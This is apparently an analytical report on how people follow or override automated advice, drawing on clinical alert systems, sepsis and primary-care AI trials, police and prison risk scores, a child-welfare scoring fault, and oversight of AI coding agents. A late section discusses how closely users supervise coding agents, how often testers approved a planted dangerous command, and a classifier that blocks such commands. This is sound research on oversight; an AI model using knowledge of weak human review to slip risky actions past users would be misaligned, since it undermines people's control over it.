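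However, relying on the assistant was reasonable, because it saved time and had been accurate. On long videos, it had been right 90% of the time in the first round and 96% in the second, while people in the videos-only group who watched the relevant passage were right 86% of the time. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a good system suddenly fails, and people might treat a system that had always been poor quite differently.

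### Who consults, and on which questions

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants requested AI advice for 81% of the events. They were more likely to request it when they were less confident in their own planning and more confident in the AI. Both kinds of confidence also predicted how closely the wording of their plans resembled the advice.

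Other characteristics predicted either how often people requested advice or how closely their plans matched it, but not both. People who thought the AI was helpful for this task requested advice more often, but their plans were not clearly closer to it. People who often used generative AI in daily life had plans slightly closer to the advice, though they did not request it more often. A survey of attitudes could therefore predict who will consult a system without predicting who will follow its advice.

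Colombatto and colleagues had also removed an important step from each AI plan. That step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who saw the advice and 30% of the plans by people who declined it. This resembles an omission error, although the people who declined may have been better planners. The difference remained after adjusting for people's confidence in their own planning.

If people mostly consult the system on questions they find hard, the effect of advice on those questions will not apply to the others. Suppose that without advice people would correctly answer 30% of the questions they ask about and 65% of the rest, and that correct advice would raise either figure to 93%. Correct advice would then add 63 percentage points on the questions they ask about, but only 28 on the rest. Wrong advice would do more damage on the rest, because people would usually have answered those questions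 correctly on their own.

Selection matters even more when few people use a system. In a hospital trial reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with free access to a chatbot used it before only 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17%. Younger patients, men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. The researchers used the random offer of access to estimate the effect of use. This follows the same logic as dividing the effect of access by the usage rate, which at 17% multiplies both the effect and its margin of error by about six. The estimate may not hold for the other 83% of visits.

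Marcoccia and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on the film questions with optional and with automatic advice, which allows a rare test of whether an estimate from people who chose to see the advice holds for everyone. Without stakes, optional advice lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 11%. Dividing this 17-point loss by the 88% usage rate predicts a loss of 19 points if everyone saw the advice. The actual loss with automatic advice was 20 points. With stakes, the predicted loss was 15 points and the actual loss was 13. However, people with optional advice requested it on most questions, so even a large difference in its effect on the remaining questions would barely have changed the results.

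When a change lowers usage, adherence among the remaining users may rise or fall. It may rise because the people who stop are those who trusted the system least, or because someone who has typed a ten-character code wants to use the result. It may fall if people consult the system less because they have become more careful, as they seem to have done when money was at stake. Liu and Sinchaisri did not report how much weight people gave to advice they had used a code to get, so their results don't show whether a longer code raises or lowers adherence.

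Adherence in a system's logs can rise even when nobody responds to the advice differently. The earlier workplace had equal numbers of light users (20% usage, 30% adherence) and heavy users (80% usage, 90% adherence). If an extra login step reduces usage to 5% among the light users and 70% among the heavy users, adherence in the logs rises from 78% to 86%, while the system's influence falls from 39% to 32% of potential conflicts. A manager who looked only at adherence might wrongly conclude that the login step had made people less critical.

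## Records and trials from working clinics

Hospital logs of how staff respond to alerts cover far more decisions than any experiment. The software typically records when each alert appeared, whether the doctor opened it, and whether she accepted or overrode it. It does not record what she would have done without the alert, and often nobody establishes whether the alert was right.

Researchers can record what a health worker would do without the system, which the log does not show. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan for each patient before a language model commented on it. The workers could then revise the plan. The draft serves as a proxy for the decision they would have made without the model. Laboratory tests and physicians who examined the same patients provided a separate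 check on both versions.

### What counts as an override

Even the entries "accepted" and "overridden" can be misleading. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease. Primary care doctors overrode the alert more than half of the time. Their most common reasons were that they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, so many of them were postponing the decision rather than rejecting the advice.

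Acceptance was no more reliable. The alert came with an order already selected, and doctors who placed that order signed it only about a third of the time. One order that went through was for losartan, which the patient later found listed on a visit summary. The patient wrote that they had never taken it, and the doctor replied that there may have been a misunderstanding.

Doctors' reasons for accepting or rejecting an alert also depend on their patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about painkillers for people whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), with rates of 96% in emergency departments and 43% in rheumatology. Across all departments, they accepted 40% of alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before and 96% when the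 patient had not. Rheumatologists probably see many long-term users, so their lower rate does not necessarily mean they are more sceptical of the system. A patient's good experience with a drug is relevant evidence, and the alert's designers may not have taken it into account.

### Ignored alerts and trusted silence

Drug interaction alerts have some of the highest override rates in medicine. The most recent review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), found high override rates but no consistent measure of alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alerts because there are too many. Another review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, reports override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

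Such rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts deserved a response. The same review describes a hospital whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who accepted only the four alerts that mattered would override 92% of them, but so would a doctor who accepted four at random, who would usually miss all four important ones. The hospital withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%.

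The second doctor's behaviour can develop from habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that after enough false alarms, clinicians may override alerts automatically and so miss the true ones.

A doctor who dismisses nearly every alert may still show automation bias by trusting that a prescription is safe when no alert appears. Suppose a hospital's doctors write 1,000 prescriptions. The system raises alerts on 100, and the doctors override 87 of them. Six of the other 900 prescriptions involve dangerous combinations that are missing from the system's database. Before the hospital installed the system, doctors looked up unfamiliar combinations and would have caught four of the six. Now they assume that any dangerous combination would trigger an alert, and they catch one. The system has caused three omission errors, which the log doesn't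 record because no alert appeared.

Doctors who are tired of false alarms might also come to distrust the system when it gives no alert, as the students in Wiczorek's experiment apparently did. But false alarms interrupt doctors all day, while they may never hear about a drug interaction the system missed, so they could well go on trusting it when it gives no alert. Override rates don't show which of these happens.

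### A sepsis warning from alert to treatment

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitors hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that requires early antibiotics. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers two years of its use at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. The system places an icon in the patient list rather than interrupting clinicians. A clinician who clicks on the icon sees the reasons for the alert and can enter whether the patient has sepsis.

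| Stage | Patient encounters | Share of the previous stage | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS screens the patient | 469,419 | | |
| TREWS raises an alert | 31,591 | 6.7% | How often the system speaks up |
| A clinician enters an evaluation | 28,243 | 89% | Usage, among alerts |
| The clinician confirms sepsis | 10,644 | 38% | Agreement, the nearest figure to adherence |

A usage rate of 89% is unusually high. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one health system in 2023 acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a different sepsis model, made by Epic. But the 89% includes evaluations that came too late to matter much. Clinicians entered 53% within an hour of the alert and 73% within three hours. The 89% also leaves out anyone who noticed the icon and treated the patient without entering anything.

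The 38% does not measure adherence, because some clinicians would have diagnosed sepsis without the alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that at one hospital, TREWS was changed in response to clinicians' feedback so that it waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This probably made the alerts more accurate, but also more likely to arrive when a clinician already suspected sepsis. A doctor who has already ordered a blood culture, for example, will readily agree with an alert that follows. The Epic model had a severe form of this problem. Its reported success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when evaluators used only data from before a blood culture order.

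The 38% also includes both correct and incorrect alerts. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who met the study's criteria for sepsis. The published counts imply that they confirmed about 25% of those for other patients, so they were not accepting alerts blindly.

Even so, those others account for about half of the confirmed alerts (5,256 of 10,644). Some may be commission errors that led to unnecessary antibiotics. Others may be patients who had an infection but were treated in time, so they never met the criteria, which include organ dysfunction. Henry and colleagues did not measure over-prescription and left the question to future work.

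TREWS never flagged 1,772 of the 9,805 patients with sepsis (18%). If clinicians were slower to recognise sepsis in these patients because no icon had appeared, the delays were omission errors, but the study did not compare these patients with similar ones in a hospital without TREWS.

At the last stage, treatment, the median time to an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it in time. Henry and colleagues call this an association, but a later review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, presents it as a reduction that TREWS caused.

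The two groups of patients would have differed even if TREWS had no influence. Suppose one clinician already suspects sepsis when the icon appears. She confirms the alert and orders antibiotics an hour later. Another thinks his patient has heart failure and dismisses the alert, then changes his mind and orders antibiotics after three hours. The first patient receives antibiotics two hours sooner, although the alert changed neither clinician's decision.

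Henry and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age, symptoms and severity, the time of day and the department, but they could not adjust for what each clinician already suspected. They also compared all alerts that clinicians evaluated within three hours with all those they did not, and found a smaller difference of 1.12 hours. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the clinician believed the alert, but patients whose alerts were evaluated quickly may simply have had a clinician nearby. Clinicians were more likely to respond in time in the emergency department, and less likely when their unit had received many alerts in the past day.

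The hospitals' data may contain a fairer comparison group. Before each launch, TREWS ran in the background without showing its alerts. Researchers could compare the patients it would have flagged during that period with all those it flagged after launch, whether or not anyone responded to the alerts, although they would have to allow for other changes in care.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, included such a comparison group in its study of AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinical officers' notes. Clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya and complete three years of training and a one-year internship.

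In the first version, from 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in about 60% of visits. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. Clinicians had changed their notes in only 38% of these encounters. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes, a surprisingly high share given how seldom clinicians changed their notes. Clinicians may have been especially receptive to harmful advice, or some of it may have matched what they had already written.

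The second version automatically checks the notes whenever a clinician moves on from an important field, then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda randomly gave this version to about half of its clinicians in early 2025. The trial covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. For the clinicians without access, the tool ran silently and recorded the colours it would have shown.

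Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of at least one part of the notes came back red.

| | Without access | With access, at the start | With access, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check red | 45–50% | 45% | 35% |
| Left in red | About 40% | 35–40% | 20% |

At first, the warnings made hardly any difference, although Penda judged them generally sound. Penda then began a campaign to encourage use. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. The left-in-red rate fell to 20%, half that of the group without access.

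The halving overstates how closely clinicians followed the warnings they saw, because they also learned to avoid triggering them. In the group without access, roughly five in six visits that started red also ended red. At that rate, about 29% of visits in the other group would have ended red. The actual figure was 20%, so only about half of the gap between the groups seems to come from clinicians responding to warnings during the visit. The rest comes from notes that no longer triggered a warning.

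Independent physicians then rated a sample of the notes without knowing who had used the tool. In the first month, clinicians with access made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, differences that could be due to chance. During the campaign, the reductions were 16% and 13%, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The campaign may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month.

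The physicians who gave the ratings saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could raise the ratings more than it improves care. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Rewarding clinicians for a low left-in-red rate is risky because the rate counts every override as a failure, even when the advice was bad. By the end, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red, which is desirable only if the warnings are almost always right.

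Even among visits whose diagnosis ended in green, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5%. Among those whose treatment ended in green, they found a treatment error in 33.6%. Clinicians do pay attention to the absence of a warning, because before Penda added the green tick, they would wait in case a yellow or red alert was coming. The study does not report whether clinicians checked their own work less after seeing green.

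### The randomized trial of AI Consult

A trial focused on patients' health followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

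Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the control group.

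The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Benefits in rare cases are particularly hard to detect. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that, without AI Consult, she would have sent home an infant who turned out to have a heart defect. Simulations for the trial suggested that finding a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

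In the trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A red alert appears when the model flags a problem with something the clinician has written or left out, so the share of alerts followed resembles a switch fraction. That share ranges from about 20% if partial changes are excluded to 77% if they are counted in full.

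The panel rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It considered 72% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Since nearly all of the advice was sound, the clinicians erred mainly by following it too little.

This may be one reason the tool had no clear effect on treatment failure. Unlike the campaign a few months earlier, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but their patients with fever were no more likely to receive the correct antibiotic treatment. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network. Some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult before and kept habits they learned from using it, which would shrink the measured effect.

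### A trial of a whole screening procedure

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of screening about 106,000 Swedish women for breast cancer. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

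The AI procedure detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026). The trial showed that the AI procedure was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

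These results show the effect of access to the whole procedure, and comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of adherence. Radiologists may have found more cancers because they followed the AI's marks. They may also have looked harder at mammograms that the AI had assigned to two readers, which could have produced the gain even if they ignored the marks. Separating these explanations would require a third group in which AI sorted the mammograms but gave radiologists no other help.

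Adherence to the AI's sorting is also built into the procedure and does not depend on the radiologists' judgment. If the AI wrongly assigns the mammogram of a woman with cancer to a single reader, she gets no second reading, however sceptical of the AI that reader is. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI did not mark them, as readers did in Taib's experiment. If so, the procedure found more additional cancers than the radiologists missed in this way.

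### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

Doctors may also follow AI to protect themselves in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes a study in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented invented malpractice cases to mock jurors. The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

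In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had also found nothing wrong, although the radiologist had made the same mistake.

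This gives radiologists a reason to comply with an AI's flags and also to rely on it when it flags nothing. A radiologist who is 98% sure that a flag is false may still order another scan, because a lawsuit is far more likely to come from the 2% of cases in which the flag is right. The hospital's log would record that she accepted the AI's finding, even though she thought it was false. Bernstein worries that such defensive medicine will raise costs and make patients anxious. When the AI flags nothing, a radiologist with a slight suspicion has less reason to fear a lawsuit if she doesn't follow it up.

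The experiment tested jurors, so it does not show how much fear of a lawsuit changes what radiologists do. There is little guidance from real cases yet, because courts have set few precedents.

Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. Penn State describes a later study in which the same team used the same hypothetical case to test how the order of work affects blame. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. A second reading would also give radiologists a chance to form their own judgment, but it takes time, and hospitals often adopt AI to save time.

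## Records from public agencies and coding tools

Many public officials have to obtain a score for every case they handle, whereas a doctor can often leave an alert unopened. Usage in these agencies is therefore close to 100%, and only adherence can vary. The available figures for three European systems show only how often officials agreed with the system or overrode it. A software fault in an American child-welfare office allowed a better test of adherence.

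### Police risk scores in Spain

In most of Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire in VioGén, which estimates the risk of another assault. Police had made more than 7.1 million of these assessments by January 2025, according to *Instrucción 1/2025*, an Interior Ministry order (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). *Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén* (2026) lists four risk levels, from low to extreme, each with protective measures that the police must carry out.

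Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers leave VioGén's score unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to VioGén's data and took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. The police have since changed the questionnaire and the rules for using it. Eticas also writes that 95% of officers leave the score unchanged, which is a different claim. If every officer raised the score in 5% of their cases, it would be unchanged in 95% of cases, even though every officer had overridden it at least once.

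Eticas concludes that officers are relying on the system instead of their own judgment. They may be, but the 95% figure is weak evidence of it. Martínez Garay (2025) explains in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that officers can raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a score is too high has no way to record her disagreement.

Officers also influence the score before they see it. Martínez Garay's team at the University of Valencia interviewed two policewomen, who said that nearly every item on the questionnaire requires a judgment, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may answer accordingly, and the score will then match the officer's own view.

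In 2019, the ministry added a second scale to the questionnaire, for the risk of very serious or lethal violence. If that risk is high, the system automatically raises a low rating to medium or high. Officers would probably have raised some of these ratings themselves, so the override rate could have fallen without any change in how much they defer to the system.

Workload and blame may also affect how closely officers follow the score. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when they are busy. Raising the level also creates work, because the police must then do more to protect the woman. An officer who follows the score can point to it if something goes wrong. *The algorithmic state and the abdication of human judgement* argues that officials using Spain's risk tools disregard their own judgment partly from automation bias and partly from defensive habits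 in the civil service.

In 2022, VioGén rated the risk to Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The case shows how much harm a wrong low score can do, but it can't show whether the officers would have rated the risk higher on their own.

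A low score is only modest evidence of safety. Martínez Garay describes an evaluation in which researchers who had helped develop the system examined 7,147 new complaints. Over about ten months, 14.3% of the cases led to another report of violence, including 17% of those rated medium or higher and 9% of the rest. Police protection may have prevented some assaults in the higher-rated group, so the score may separate the two groups better than these figures suggest. Even so, an officer with strong evidence of danger would have good reason to raise a low score.

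### Prisoners in Catalonia and jobseekers in Poland

Catalan prisons use a system called RisCanvi to inform decisions about leave and parole. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter up to 43 risk factors. The program then rates the prisoner's risk of outcomes such as violent reoffending as low, medium or high, and about a hundred "validators" decide whether the rating is right. Jordi Camps, a justice department official, says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases.

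The 95% agreement rate is an official's estimate, and the validators see the algorithm's risk level before they choose their own. Reoffending is hard to predict. According to AlgorithmWatch, a 2014 report showed that RisCanvi had rated 77% of later reoffenders as medium or high risk, but more than four in five prisoners with those ratings did not reoffend. Two people who judged such uncertain cases separately would probably disagree in more than 5% of cases, unless most prisoners were plainly low-risk. The algorithm has therefore probably influenced the validators, but the size of that influence can't be determined from the agreement rate.

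Validators may also find it hard to recognise when a level is wrong. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, an audit of RisCanvi, reports that professionals who work with the system often do not fully understand how it works.

The lowest override rate comes from Poland, where clerks in employment offices changed a program's result in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The program sorted each unemployed person into one of three groups using a questionnaire, and the group determined what help the person could get. The offices used this system from 2014 until the government abolished it in 2019.

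### What a low override rate can mean

The table shows three imaginary police offices that each handle 100 cases with a system like VioGén. In each office, officers raise the system's risk level in five cases, so they keep it in 95% of cases.

| What the officer would have chosen alone, and what happened | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same level | 95 | 65 | 65 |
| A higher level, but she accepted the score | 0 | 30 | 0 |
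| A lower level, but the rules did not allow it | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| A higher level, and she raised it | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In office A, officers act on every disagreement. In office B, they accept 30 of the 35 scores they disagree with, so adherence is 86%. The reason may be automation bias, lack of time, or a supervisor who dislikes overrides. Adherence is also 86% in office C, but officers there are following a rule. Training them to think more critically would not change their adherence, because they already disagree with the scores but can't act on it.

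### Wrong scores in a child-welfare office

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a system that sometimes displayed the wrong score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at a child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The score combines predictions of whether the authorities will remove a child from the home and whether someone will report the family again.

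If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". A screener could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some scores because its database queries wrongly returned zeros for some information about families, such as their history with the agency. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected records and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation, and the 7.5% of calls with no score. This left 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

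| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Corrected score qualified for the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Corrected score qualified for the mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Screen showed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |

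Because of these errors, some calls had similar corrected scores but very different displayed scores, and others had the same displayed score but different corrected scores. This allowed the researchers to separate the score's influence from coincidental agreement, which isn't possible with an override rate.

Screeners must have noticed signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they were about twice as likely to investigate those whose score should have been higher. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated all calls with the same score equally often.

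The reverse comparison, between calls with similar corrected scores but different displayed scores, measures how much the displayed score changed decisions. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, screeners investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, so these errors seem to have caused few omission errors. If the share had fallen from 71% to 36% when the score was much too low, the wrong scores would have prevented about half of the investigations.

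There is less evidence that screeners resisted scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that were mistakenly labeled mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls with that label. But they might have investigated far fewer of the mislabeled calls without the label, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not estimate how many. Outside the highest scores, screeners investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls for which the same score was correct, as one would expect if they were following the score.

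Among calls that screeners sent for investigation with scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of the families for services when the score was too low, compared with 15% of the families in the other calls. This suggests that the screeners had recognised real need, rather than agreeing with the corrected score by chance.

The fault did not affect families at random. Wrongly returned zeros could only affect those with something on record, and a screener can easily notice a long record. The researchers also recalculated the scores later, after some details had changed, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. If a caller had already given the screener the right name, the screener's decision would match the recalculated score better than the displayed one, even if she had not questioned the tool.

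Screeners investigated 58% of the highest-risk calls before the tool was introduced and 71% afterward, an increase De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the tool. This is puzzling because, after the launch, the displayed score made little difference to how often screeners investigated these calls. Perhaps using the tool led screeners to pay more attention to a family's records in general, or perhaps something else changed at the same time.

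The screeners had advantages many officials lack. They could look up the correct information in the records behind the score, and they had done the job without a score before. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

### Coding agents that people choose to supervise less

People who use an AI coding agent can often choose how closely to supervise it. Anthropic's Claude Code writes software, edits files and runs commands. When Anthropic studied Claude Code's users in early 2026, the default setting required them to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. Each action the agent proposes is a recommendation, and users who turn on automatic approval accept all of its recommendations in advance.

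Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the periods from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

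Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also reports that only 0.8% of agent actions through its public interface for developers appear irreversible, so stepping in later is usually soon enough.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching closely. Users made only 32% of interruptions to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share is the same for new and experienced users, new users corrected or informed the agent in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%.

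Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs, which leave more time for an interruption in each turn. If a new user interrupts 5% of turns and each turn contains 10 actions, that user interrupts once every 200 actions. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns, with 30 actions in each, would interrupt only once every 333 actions.

The averages also don't show that the same people both approve actions automatically and interrupt often. Some experienced users may approve everything automatically and rarely look, while others approve by hand and interrupt often. People who dislike the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the increase in automatic approval may partly reflect their leaving.

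Users can step in when something goes wrong only if they notice it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

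Experienced users therefore seem to supervise differently, and for some kinds of error they also supervise less. Users who rely on interrupting an agent can stop it when it is visibly editing the wrong file, but they are much less likely to catch a plausible calculation that gives the wrong answer.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Automatic approval removes more human oversight if people read prompts carefully when they approve them by hand. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because if only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but they may do so because they want something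 different, not because they found a mistake.

A controlled test gives much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Hardly anyone would run such a command unprompted, so nearly all of the approvals count as adherence. Because the command was visible in the prompt, the approvals are also what psychologists call commission errors.

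Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have gotten into the habit of responding without reading. But unless the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, the testers who saw that many prompts may have been people who clicked faster from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative called auto mode, in which a second program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share to 89.6%.

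In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans. Users who keep it see far fewer prompts, so later approval rates will not be comparable with the 97%. If the remaining prompts concern riskier actions, users may approve fewer of them without having become more careful.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as the possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The article sets no maximum for adherence and no method for measuring it.

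These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in policing or public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

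The Act's list of high-risk uses includes predicting who will become a victim of crime and, in some circumstances, who will reoffend. The list seems to cover VioGén and RisCanvi, but Martínez Garay's team thinks neither tool meets the Act's definition of AI, because neither learns after its release. This reading is disputable because the definition does not require a system to adapt, only that it "may exhibit adaptiveness". If the team is right, the rule on automation bias might not apply to two of Europe's best-known risk tools.

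Measuring how staff respond to wrong output would give better evidence of effective oversight than records showing that they were trained about automation bias. In Skitka's flight experiments, such training did not reduce omission errors.

One way to measure adherence to wrong scores is to plant errors in closed or invented cases, as Anthropic did with its harmless prompts. Suppose officers who see a wrong low score rate 50% of dangerous cases low, while similar officers who see no score rate 20% of them low. By the earlier formula, adherence to the wrong scores is 30 ÷ 80, or about 38%. Testing wrong high scores separately would show whether officers resist one kind of error better than the other, as the child-welfare screeners may have done.

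In a random sample of real cases, an agency could ask officers to record their own assessment of the risk level before they see the score. This would give a switch fraction that includes cases where officers first chose a lower level than the system, which are hidden under VioGén's current rules. Writing down a judgment first may make people less likely to follow bad advice, as it did in Yan's experiment, so the sample could understate adherence in everyday work. The agency could also log whether officers open the underlying records before accepting a score, and compare busy and quiet shifts to see whether time pressure reduces checking.

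## Evidence from courts

American judges can usually overrule a risk score, and in some courts they can decide a case without looking at the score. A score may therefore have little effect either because judges never look at it or because they look at it and disagree.

### From a score to a recommended action

Since 1976, Kentucky has scored the risk posed by people who are arrested, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how judges learned a defendant's risk level in 2011. A court employee interviewed the defendant, filled in a checklist and phoned a judge within 24 hours. Items such as a pending case or a past failure to appear in court added points. A total of 0 to 5 meant a low risk of a new arrest or a missed court date, 6 to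 13 a moderate risk, and 14 to 24 a high risk. The judge heard the level but not the points, and set bail within minutes.

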